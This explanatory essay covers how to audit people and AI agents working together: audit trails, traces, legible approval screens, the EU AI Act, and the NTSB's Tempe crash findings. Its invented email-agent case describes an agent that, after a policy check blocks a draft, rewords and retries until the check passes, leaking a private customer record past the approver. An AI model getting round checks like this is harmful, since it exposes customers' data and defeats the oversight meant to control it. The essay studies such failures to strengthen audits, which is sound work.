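# Auditing people and AI systems that work together: audit trails, understandable design and incident investigation

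## What is audited when a person works with an AI system

An audit compares what an organisation or system did with a stated standard, using evidence that an outsider can check. So far, AI audits have concentrated on the model. An evaluator gives it test inputs, usually before release, and scores the outputs. But many AI systems work alongside people. A doctor reads a scan with a model's suggestion beside it, or an office worker approves emails written by an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending an email or changing a file. The outcome then also depends on the person and on what the software lets them see and do.

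*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of its operator, the person who supervises its work. An automatic policy check had blocked the agent's first attempt to send an email, and a person approved the second after the agent changed the content. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether policy was followed, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems in use today would not let the company answer any of these questions confidently.

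Suppose the provider, the organisation that built the agent, runs the model on a thousand similar requests and finds private data in five of the drafts. This shows that the fault can occur and roughly how often. It does not show whether the model put the private data into this particular email or the outside service returned it mixed in with something harmless. Nor does it show why the check passed the second version or what the approver had on the screen. Five runs of a thousand requests each would not answer these questions either, even if no draft contained private data.

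Testing the model alone can favor the system that sends more bad emails. In an invented example, one model puts private data into 20 of every 1,000 email drafts, and its approver, who has learned to be suspicious, catches nine in ten of those, so two bad emails go out. A second model makes the mistake in only 5 drafts per 1,000, but its approver has stopped reading closely and catches one in five, so four bad emails go out. The rate of bad emails is *p*(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of faulty drafts and *c* is the share of those that the approver catches. A model test measures only *p*. And *c* may well fall as *p* falls, because people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have less to do, a difficulty that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) counts among the unsolved problems of automation.

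In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) give broader reasons to audit more than the model. A deployed model is usually part of a pipeline with data sources and other software, the data drift over time, and users change their behaviour in response to the outputs. Much of the behaviour that matters appears only after release. Vadlamani and colleagues list human-AI interaction audits as one of six kinds of audit, along with audits of function, operations, safety and security, legal compliance and large-scale impact. They concede that there are no good benchmarks for the interaction and that it is unclear where an evaluator should start.

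### The human-AI pair and its three arrangements

The unit to audit is the human-AI pair, meaning one or more people and an AI system that together produce a decision or action, along with the display and working rules that connect them. The working rules specify, for example, who must approve what, how long they have and whether they may refuse. The word "pair" does not imply partnership here. Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates or collaborators because he thinks it blurs who is responsible, and an audit does not require those terms. The people and organisations in and around the pair are still responsible for what it does.

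Three arrangements are common:

- **The AI advises and the person decides.** The agent drafts the email, and the operator copies the text into a mail program, edits it and sends it.
- **The AI proposes an action and the person approves.** The agent prepares the email and sends it once somebody clicks "approve". This is the arrangement in the email case.
- **The AI acts and the person reviews afterwards.** The agent sends its emails unassisted, and a supervisor reads some or all of them later.

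They match levels 4, 5 and 7 of a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 and that engineers still use. The neighbouring levels are useful to an auditor because real deployments slip into them. At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, so an approver who is away from the desk consents by default. At level 7 the computer must tell the person what it did, whereas at level 8 it does so only if asked. A company that describes its arrangement as review afterwards is therefore running at level 8 if no notice reaches the supervisor.

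Shneiderman reproduces this scale and criticizes it for having a single dimension, which makes every step towards automation look like a step away from human control. He argues that good design can provide a great deal of both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but its user can preview the picture and change the focus with a touch. An auditor therefore cannot infer much about a person's control from the name of the arrangement. An approver who has a few seconds for each of three hundred requests a day may have less control than a reviewer who reads everything the next morning and can undo it.

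Reviewing actions afterwards works best when they can be reversed. Shneiderman notes that after the flash crashes caused by high-speed trading programs, market managers with adequate logs of the trades could often repair the damage. Nobody can repair a disclosure in that way, so reviewing an email after it is sent can only help with the next one.

A single run often mixes these arrangements. An agent like the one in the email case might read customer records and call outside services freely, and stop for approval only before sending. If it should not have opened a particular record, the mistake happened several steps before a person had a chance to object. An auditor should therefore classify each type of action separately rather than the deployment as a whole.

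### Failures of the AI, the person and the connection

The same email, with the same disclosure in it, could have come about in quite different ways.

| What happened before the email went out | Where the failure lies | Would a test of the model alone find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied a private field into a draft that did not need it | The AI | Yes, as a rate over many drafts |
| After the block, the agent reworded the draft until the check let it through | The AI, helped by a weak check | Only if the test includes the check and the retry |
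| The approver had the whole email on the screen and clicked without reading | The person | No |
| The approver's screen left out the attachment that held the private data | The connection | No |
| The approver read everything, but no rule said that the field was private | The connection | No |

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much can depend on the connection between people and an automated system. The aircraft's automatic flight control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that the system could not fail, so the user manual did not mention it and the pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Examining the software would have revealed the reliance on one sensor, and examining the pilots' actions would have shown that they did not take over in time. The omission from the manual falls outside both examinations, yet it left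 the pilots with very little chance of taking over in time.

Shneiderman goes further and holds that human mistakes should count as design failures, since guards and better controls could have prevented them. This view has considerable merit, because organisations find it easy to blame the last person who acted, and an audit that stops there will change nothing. Taken literally, though, it leaves no mistakes that count as human failures. Some approvers have the information, the time and the authority, and still approve things without proper scrutiny, perhaps out of automation bias (the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence). One workable test is whether an equally competent colleague with the same screen, workload and rules would probably have approved too. If so, the failure lies in the connection between the person and the system, and replacing the approver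 will not help.

Harm may also require several failures at once. In the email case, a faulty draft had to be written, the policy check had to pass it, and a person had to approve it. An auditor who looks for a single cause will probably find one of these failures and leave the other two uncorrected.

### Records, and what people do with them

The terms "log", "trace" and "audit trail" are easily confused. A log is any automatic record of events in a system. In the email case, one log might hold the database query, another the outgoing message, and a third, in a different program, the click on "approve". A trace links the log entries from one run to show which step led to which, in this case from the query to the first draft, the block, the second draft, the approval and the sending. An audit trail is a protected record that lets an authorised outsider establish who or what did what, when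 and with what authority.

Each of these demands more than the one before. With separate logs, the auditor can see that the agent queried the records and that an email left the organization. But without links between the logs, as Nian and colleagues point out, the auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Even a complete trace is poor evidence if the team that runs the agent could have edited it, or if it shows a click on "approve" but not who clicked or whether that person had the right to approve.

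Monitoring and auditing are different uses of such records. People monitor a system while it runs to catch trouble early, and audit it to judge a stated question against a stated standard. A monitor on the email agent might have raised an alarm at the block and the quick retry, while an audit would determine whether the second email broke the policy. The same records can serve both purposes. Investigators long used flight recorders only after accidents, but safety staff now analyse recordings of every flight for early signs of trouble, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

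Vadlamani and colleagues do not separate auditing from monitoring. They want an audit to be a continuously updated statistical estimate of the risk that a deployed system is violating constraints such as fairness or safety. For the email agent, such an audit might find that between two and six emails in every thousand disclose something private. That finding would help a regulator or a manager decide whether to leave the agent running, but not a recipient who wants to know about one email. Nian and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate matter for this sort of reason, and their definitions fit the investigation of single events better.

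Those definitions cover three terms. *Accountability* is the goal, achieved when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. *Auditing* means reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, and their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

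The claim holds for accountability as Nian and colleagues define it, which includes finding out what happened. Without that requirement, a court could hold the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to use, accountable by making it pay for the disclosure, even if nobody knew a single step of the run. But nobody could then trace the responsibility chain (the sequence of people, agents and tools through which the action passed from request to authorisation to execution), so nobody would know what to repair. Auditability is not enough for accountability, because someone also has to carry out the audit.

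### Auditability and legibility

Auditability serves outsiders who examine a system later, while legibility serves the people working with it at the time. A system is legible when those people can understand its behaviour. The email case shows that a system can have either property without the other, so designers can't count on getting one by building the other.

In one hypothetical system, the agent writes a complete, signed record of every query, draft, block and retry, with several hundred entries, while the approver sees only a small window with the words "Send reply to customer?" and two buttons. An auditor can reconstruct the run second by second, but the approver does not know that a check stopped an earlier draft and has no practical way to find out. The system is auditable but not legible to the approver, and the audit will mainly show that the approval was not a meaningful safeguard.

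In the reverse case, the approver sees the full text with the customer's data highlighted, a note that the policy check blocked an earlier version, and the reason for the block. The approver understands the situation well and makes a considered choice. But the display disappears after the click, the agent overwrites its log at midnight, and the sent email is the only trace of the approval. When the complaint arrives, the approver can only rely on memory. This system is legible but not auditable, because no one can prove whether the approver chose well or whether the display showed the email's contents correctly.

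The second version also shows how the two depend on each other. To judge whether a display gave the operator a fair chance, the auditor needs a record of what it showed at that moment. Few people would think to keep one, because engineers see the screen as only a view of data that the system stores elsewhere.

### From flight recorders and accounting to AI

This kind of auditing draws on two older practices, flight recording and external financial audits. Aviation has long recorded both people and machines. The "black box" on a commercial aircraft keeps a second-by-second history of the aircraft's systems and the pilots' actions, as Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes. In his University of Maryland slides, *Algorithmic Transparency & Accountability* (2017), Shneiderman cites the external audits required by the US Securities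 and Exchange Commission as a model for overseeing algorithms. He also asks how independent the overseers are and whether they can compel evidence and enforce their recommendations. At about the same time, robotics researchers proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and internal status. They had built and tested several by the time of Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

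Shneiderman's February 2020 guidelines for human-centred AI recommend detailed audit trails, modelled on flight recorders, for reviewing failures and near misses. One of his examples is a pain-relief pump that the patient triggers. Software sets a safe dose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps and reviews their audit trails. That October, Shneiderman (2020) listed fifteen recommendations in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, with audit trails first and external audits by accounting firms twelfth. The magazine Research Features, describing the accompanying article, says the trails should accurately record who did what and when, and include a history of who designed, coded, tested and revised the system. This covers more than a trace of a single run. A later paper he co-authored, summarised in the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits*,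 places audit trails between prior risk assessment and the enforcement of safety requirements. These were proposals by analogy, and Research Features adds that each recommendation still needed research and testing. The analogy fits agents less well than pumps, because an aircraft recorder stores a known list of measurements from a known machine, whereas an agent may choose its tools as it runs, and no one can list in advance everything it might do.

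## Setting the question, the standard and the auditor's access

An auditor cannot examine everything an agent might do, so planning an audit is mostly deciding what to leave out. The auditor first specifies the decision or action under audit, decides which of the people, software and working rules behind it to include, and chooses criteria that the evidence could show were not met. It makes sense to decide who will do the work and negotiate access only after these steps, because auditors who start with access tend to ask only the questions they can answer from existing logs.

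### Naming the action under audit

"Did the approval of the second draft comply with the company's rule against sending private data to outsiders?" gives an auditor a specific action, moment and rule to check, whereas "Is the email agent safe?" is too vague to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) arranges audit questions on a spectrum from exploratory through structured and focused to specific. Exploratory questions suit a new deployment, where broad probing can reveal unforeseen harms. A complaint about one email needs a specific question.

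The auditor also has to settle what kind of audit this is. The six kinds that Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish come from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. For the email agent, they would cover the following:

- **Functional:** whether the drafts are still accurate months after release.
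- **Operational:** whether the database connection, the logging and the rest of the infrastructure work reliably.
- **Human-AI interaction:** how approvers understand, trust and respond to the drafts.
- **Safety and security:** whether a hostile incoming message could make the agent leak data.
- **Compliance:** whether the handling of customer records follows the law and company policy.
- **Large-scale impact:** whether the agent serves some groups of customers worse than others.

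The disclosure in the email case involves at least three of these, so the labels are more useful for spotting omissions than for dividing up the work.

Rao and colleagues define the human category, which they call human factors monitoring, mainly by whether the system is transparent to people and produces good outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues borrow the category and add trust and automation bias, which matter because approvers may stop reading even a perfectly transparent display. They also remark that this kind of audit lacks good benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with known answers, but an approver's response also depends on workload, experience and how often the agent has been wrong lately, so a score from one office may not hold in another. User feedback is a poor substitute because, as participants in the NIST workshops warned, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or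 answer them only when they are unhappy. For now, an auditor has to build the test from the deployer's own cases.

### Drawing the boundary

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that extend beyond the model. They identified six elements that an audit's boundary can include, shown here with their counterparts in the email case: input data (the customer records and the outside service's reply), the model, output (the drafts), user interaction (the approval window), deployment (the company's rules and staffing) and the wider ecosystem (the other firms the agent depends on).

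A reasonable starting rule is to include in the audit anything that could have changed whether this email went out. That covers the policy check and the manager who decided how many approvals each person handles in an hour, but not the model's skill at writing code. The auditor will not have access to everything the rule covers, such as the outside service's own logs, and should list these items as gaps rather than narrow the audit to exclude them.

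Dependencies on other firms are easy to forget. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning, which disrupted more than 60 downstream accounts. Examining Belo's staff or the model's answers would not have revealed that risk.

Davis and colleagues also set out three conditions that aerospace audits of this type meet. The auditors are independent outsiders, they follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and they test at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole email process needs evidence from the whole process rather than a model score. AI practice is a long way from this. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. About two-thirds of the documents in their own review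 propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one.

### Five stages, with the operator added

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out the best-developed early procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They wrote it for a company's own auditors to use before a product launches, and they describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". The procedure has five stages, each producing documents used in the final report. The right-hand column below lists what else an audit of a human-AI pair needs.

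| Stage | What the auditors do in the 2020 framework | What to add for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use, the people it might harm and the principles it must meet | Name the decision that the operator makes and what the operator may refuse |
| Mapping | List who is involved, interview the people who build the system, begin a list of possible failures | Watch operators at work, and list failures that need both the AI and the operator to err |
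| Artifact collection | Check that design documents, descriptions of the training data and summaries of the model's performance exist | Collect working rules, training material, staffing levels and the screens as operators see them |
| Testing | Probe the system with difficult or hostile inputs, and rank risks by likelihood and severity | Test the operator and the AI together, at a normal workload |
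| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs, write the report | Include repairs to the display, the workload and the rules, with a date for a retest |

The list of possible failures is a tool from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. For each step, the team writes down how it could go wrong, what would follow and how to prevent it. For the email agent's approval step, the team might write that the window omits an attachment, so a private file goes out and nobody notices until the recipient complains.

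Raji and colleagues warn that designers' idealised picture of a system can differ greatly from the users' picture, and they cite research in criminal justice and web journalism that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms. But because their audit takes place before launch, its fieldwork concerns the people who build the product, and the auditors have to anticipate the users' view.

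One of their two hypothetical products, a tool that screens reports of child abuse, shows what this leaves out. They note that its false alarms could overwhelm staff. An auditor can count the false alarms before launch. But to learn whether a caseworker who has dismissed forty of them this week still reads the forty-first carefully, the auditor has to study caseworkers using the tool or a realistic simulation of it.

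### Turning a principle into criteria that can fail

The choice of criterion can determine an audit's result. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair to Black defendants because it wrongly rated more of them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, roughly meaning that a given score implies the same risk in every group. A later auditing tool confirmed both claims.

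A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and that the tool flags 500 people, 300 of them correctly. In a second group of 1,000, 250 reoffend, and the tool flags 250 people, 150 of them correctly. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly flagged 40% of the first group (200 of 500) and 13% of the second (100 of 750). When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalise both measures, so the auditor has to say in advance which one the audit will use. Both sides in the dispute assessed only the tool's scores. An audit of the human-AI pair would also need a criterion for how judges used those scores.

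"Meaningful human oversight" is vaguer than either of these. For the email agent, an auditor could replace it with three criteria:

1. **The approver sees what will go out.** The screen shows the full text, the recipients, every attachment and any earlier block by the policy check. The auditor compares the stored screens with the sent emails for 200 randomly chosen approvals, and one omission is a failure.
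2. **The approver can refuse in time.** Nobody handles more requests per hour than a timed trial showed to be workable, and a refused email never leaves. The auditor checks the rosters and timestamps, then refuses some test emails and watches whether any of them goes out.
3. **The approver catches faults.** The auditor places seeded cases, in this instance drafts with a known fault, among the ordinary work. The approver must catch at least four in five.

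The four-in-five figure comes from the earlier formula for the rate of bad emails, *p*(1 − *c*). To keep that rate at or below a tolerance *t*, the approver's catch rate *c* must be at least 1 − *t*/*p*. With five faulty drafts per thousand and a tolerance of one bad email per thousand, the minimum is 80%. An approver who catches all 14 of 14 seeded drafts passes with about 95% confidence, because someone with a true catch rate of 80% would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time. The calculation assumes that seeded drafts are as hard to spot as real faults and that catching one does not make the approver more alert to the next.

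Someone still has to justify the tolerance of one in a thousand. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually set a level below which they consider a risk tolerable, and that AI ethics has no equivalent yet. The three criteria also leave out some things that people reasonably mean by "meaningful", such as whether an approver who refuses too often gets into trouble with a manager. Interviews are probably the best way to find that out.

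### Choosing the auditor and securing access

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warn that while audit practices and standards remain unclear, it is hard to verify a claim that a system "has been audited", whoever did the auditing. Readers who know who the auditor was can at least judge what that person could see and whom the result might embarrass.

| Auditor | Usual access | Independence | Typical blind spot |
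|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The organisation's own systems, records and staff | Weak, because the team shares its employer's interests | The other organisation's part of the system |
| Contracted outside firm | Whatever the contract grants, often documents and controlled tests | Partial, because the client pays and may set the scope | Anything the contract leaves out |
| Regulator or other public authority | Documents and logs, sometimes the system's internals | Strong towards the company | Daily working practice |

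Vadlamani and colleagues rank access by how much of the AI system the auditor can see, from "black-box" access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, to "white-box" access, which includes the model's internals and training. That scale is a poor fit for auditing a human-AI pair. An auditor with every parameter of the model may not know what the approver saw on screen. A deployer's internal auditor can interview the approver, but usually has only black-box access to the model because another company built it. An audit of the pair needs evidence from both the provider and the deployer, since each holds only part of it.

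An auditor's need for independence can conflict with the need for access. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, observes that audits require independence but work best when both sides cooperate, and that safety auditors often struggle to get evidence because they rely on help from the people they examine. He expects trade secrets and privacy law to make evidence even harder to get in AI audits. One workable compromise is for internal staff to collect the evidence while an outsider sets the criteria and picks the sample.

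Public authorities can demand evidence that a contractor would have to request, but many authorities in the EU are new to this work. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up the market surveillance authorities that enforce the EU's AI law, and enforcement can begin only where such an authority exists.

Whoever does the work should agree on the following in writing before it starts:

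- records from both the provider and the deployer, with a halt to routine deletion for the period under audit;
- a test account on the live system;
- private interviews with operators, without their managers;
- the right to choose the sample;
- the right to publish any refusal of access.

Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test a system's outputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's management and quality controls. For the email agent, an auditor could use a process audit to confirm that a rule on approvals exists, and a technology audit to measure the faulty drafts. Interviews and the test account let the auditor check whether people follow the rule at the screen.

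### The EU AI Act as a standard

An auditor can take criteria from the law where it sets duties. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those for recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that rejects job applicants would be high-risk, but one that answers customers' emails probably would not. The table summarises the six articles of the Act that bear directly on the human-AI pair, as the EU adopted them in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the later changes in the text of the Act, and an auditor should quote the current wording from a version like this.

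| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Which fields to record, except for remote biometric identification; whether to record what the operator saw |
| 13, information for deployers | The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's limits, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs | How to check that operators understand them |
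| 14, human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | How much time operators need, and how many errors they should catch |
| 19, keeping logs | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Who controls a log when several firms run parts of the system |
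| 26, duties of deployers | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its own logs for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents | How often to monitor, and how to prove competence |
| 73, serious incidents | The provider must report to the authorities within 15 days at most, or sooner for deaths and some other cases | What to do about near misses |

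Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must record at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Recording who verified the result comes close to documenting the human-AI pair. For other high-risk systems, a provider could plausibly claim to comply with a log that contains no information about the operator.

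These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them shortly before they were due to apply. Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are delayed further. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers public authorities. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these articles for years.

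The position of Article 73 is less clear because it is in a different chapter. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among the postponed sections. Providers probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027, though this is a question for a lawyer.

The Omnibus changed some of the AI Act's content as well as its dates. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their plans to monitor systems after release. Deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people who oversee them are competent.

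Technical standards should eventually supply much of the missing detail. The obvious candidate for Article 12 is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, which was still a draft in 2025. Even after the final version is out, a provider that follows it will gain a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard for that purpose. In July 2026, Data Protection Report still described the standards for the Act as work to come. An auditor can use the draft as a guide to good practice, but cannot yet treat a departure from it as a breach.

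NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any AI system, including an email agent that the EU would not class as high-risk. It calls on organisations to define who does what when people and AI work together, assess whether operators are proficient, and document how oversight works. It sets no storage period, reporting deadline or penalty, and each organisation chooses its own thresholds. The auditor can hold a company to what it documented, but a company that documented very little will pass easily. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report asked how anyone can trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. A voluntary framework cannot adequately address that concern unless an outsider also reviews the thresholds.

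### What a finding must state

A finding has to give the criterion, the evidence, the cause, the consequence, the remedy and the limits of access. An invented one for the email agent might read:

> Company rules require approvers to see every attachment before an email goes out. In 31 of 200 randomly chosen approvals, the saved copy of the approval screen did not show an attachment that the agent then sent. The approval window displays only the first attachment, and we reproduced the fault on a test account. Four of the 31 hidden files contained private customer data. The deployer should display all attachments by 1 March, and we will repeat the sample in April. The provider declined to give us the policy check's log, so we could not determine why the check passed the four files.

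The auditor can estimate from the sample that the window hid an attachment in roughly 11% to 21% of all approvals, and a full report would give that range. The stored screens show that attachments were missing but not why, so the statement about the cause needed separate evidence. Without reproducing the fault on a test account, the auditor could only have called the window's design a likely explanation. The stated consequence covers only the four files in the sample, although the same fault has presumably exposed others.

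Auditors seem most likely to leave out the limits of their access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 0 to 2 for how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the organisation had chosen and paid the evaluators. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, and the reports cover only models. But unless readers know what the auditor asked for and didn't get, they can't tell whether the auditor found no fault or was unable to look for one.

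Staufer and colleagues also recommend stating what would make a result obsolete, such as further training of the model or a change in how people use it. For a human-AI pair, the list should include a new screen layout, a higher approval quota and staff turnover, because any of these can invalidate a finding even if the model stays the same.

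## Deciding what to record

The invented finding about hidden attachments rested on saved copies of the approval screen, so the deployer must have decided to save them long before anyone complained. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. The EU AI Act leaves the choice of fields open for most systems, so it is safer to start with the questions an investigator will probably ask and then choose fields that would answer them.

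### From questions to fields

| An investigator's question | Fields for the AI and its software | Fields for the person and the screen |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | The standing instructions and all inputs, such as an incoming email | Who made the request, and in what words |
| Where did the information come from? | Every document retrieved, and every tool call with its arguments and results | Anything the operator typed in or attached |
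| Did anything go wrong on the way? | Errors, blocked attempts with the rule applied, and retries | Whether the screen mentioned them |
| What did the person decide, and on what basis? | The exact version offered for approval | What the screen displayed and for how long; the approval, edit or rejection; any reason given |
| Who had the right to allow this? | The agent's permissions at that moment | The operator's authority, who granted it and when it ends |
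| Could it happen again? | Versions of the model, its settings, the tools and the policy check | Versions of the approval window and the working rules |

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because a provider can update the model without changing the name. The record has to include the model's output, because a language model may produce different outputs from the same input, even with the same version and settings.

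For tool calls, the arguments and results matter most. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a call to a database but not the query or the data it returned. In the email case, an auditor with such a log could not tell whether the private data came from the customer records or from the outside service.

Edits and rejections are worth recording as carefully as approvals. If the operator edits a draft, the record should contain both versions, because the difference shows what the operator noticed. A rejection without a reason doesn't show whether the AI was wrong or the operator misjudged a good draft. A short, optional list of reasons probably works better than a compulsory text box, which busy people may fill with meaningless text just to continue.

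### What each record established in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how much investigators learned from having separate records of the car and the operator.

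The car's data gave them a timeline in fractions of a second. The driving software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her movement history with each switch, so it could not predict her path correctly. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed any response for one second, as designed. After that second, avoiding her still required harder braking than its design allowed, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

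From these data alone, an investigator would know that the operator reacted far too late, but not why. She might have been watching the road and failed to see the pedestrian in her dark coat, or she might have seen the pedestrian and expected the car to brake.

The inward-facing camera recorded where the operator was looking. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and for 34% of that time she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final downward look began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the software first detected the woman, and ended about 1 second before impact. But the footage could not have shown that the software had been tracking the woman for more than five seconds without braking, so an investigator who had only the footage might have blamed only the operator.

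The camera did not show what the operator was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of view. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route. Uber had recorded everything the tablet displayed and everything she did on it. She had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and it had displayed nothing that required her to. The camera had also filmed her putting a phone in the console before the drive. The crash happened at 9:58 p.m., and records from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59.

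A recording of the scene is also a poor guide to what a person could see. In the forward-facing video, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video, and a police officer in the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. At its speed before the crash, the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover that distance, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and expecting a pedestrian. Similarly, having the full text of an email in a database doesn't show that an approver saw it.

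The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber said that managers spot-checked the inward-facing video, but it had kept records only of checks that found an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Without records of the other checks, nobody can tell whether 18 was a small share of the operators checked or nearly all of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. People who review an agent's work should therefore also record the checks that find nothing wrong.

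For an email approver, a stored copy of the approval window, with the times it opened and closed, can serve the same purpose as the tablet recording in Tempe, so there is no need to film the approver's face.

### A full record of the email case

The record below illustrates the email case with invented details. A courier company has written to ask about an undelivered order. The entries for the whole run come first.

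| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | R-4417, 3 March, 10:02:05 to 10:03:21 |
| Model | Exact version and settings, with a link to the company's approval of that version |
| Standing instructions | Version 12, full text stored |
| Tools available | Customer database (read only), courier's tracking service, outgoing mail |
| Policy check and approval window | Versions 3.1 and 2.4 |
| Working rules | Version 7: an operator must approve every email to an outsider and must see every attachment first |
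| Operator | P-12, with authority to approve outside email from 8 January to 30 June, granted by manager P-03 |

The steps follow. "Parent" means the earlier step or steps that led to this one.

| Step | Parent | Time | Who or what acted | Content of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:02:05 | Operator P-12 | Request: "Answer the courier about order 5530." Input: the courier's email |
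| 2 | 1 | 10:02:09 | Agent, customer database | Query: all fields for customer C-208. Result: 14 fields, including address, date of birth and a note about late payments |
| 3 | 1 | 10:02:14 | Agent, tracking service | Query: order 5530. Result: "address incomplete" |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 10:02:31 | Agent | Draft 1, full text, with the address, date of birth and payment note |
| 5 | 4 | 10:02:32 | Policy check | Blocked. Rule: no date of birth or payment data to outsiders |
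| 6 | 5 | 10:02:47 | Agent | Draft 2, a retry of draft 1. Text of 150 words with the address only. Attachments: a delivery form and a copy of the customer record |
| 7 | 6 | 10:02:48 | Policy check | Passed. Parts examined: text only |
| 8 | 7 | 10:03:10 | Approval window | Image of the screen. Displayed: recipient, text, delivery form. Not displayed: customer record, the block at step 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 10:03:19 | Operator P-12 | Approved after 9 seconds, no edits, no reason given |
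| 10 | 9 | 10:03:20 | Agent, outgoing mail | Sent draft 2 with both attachments to the courier |
| 11 | 10 | 10:03:21 | Mail server, in its own log | Accepted one message with two attachments |

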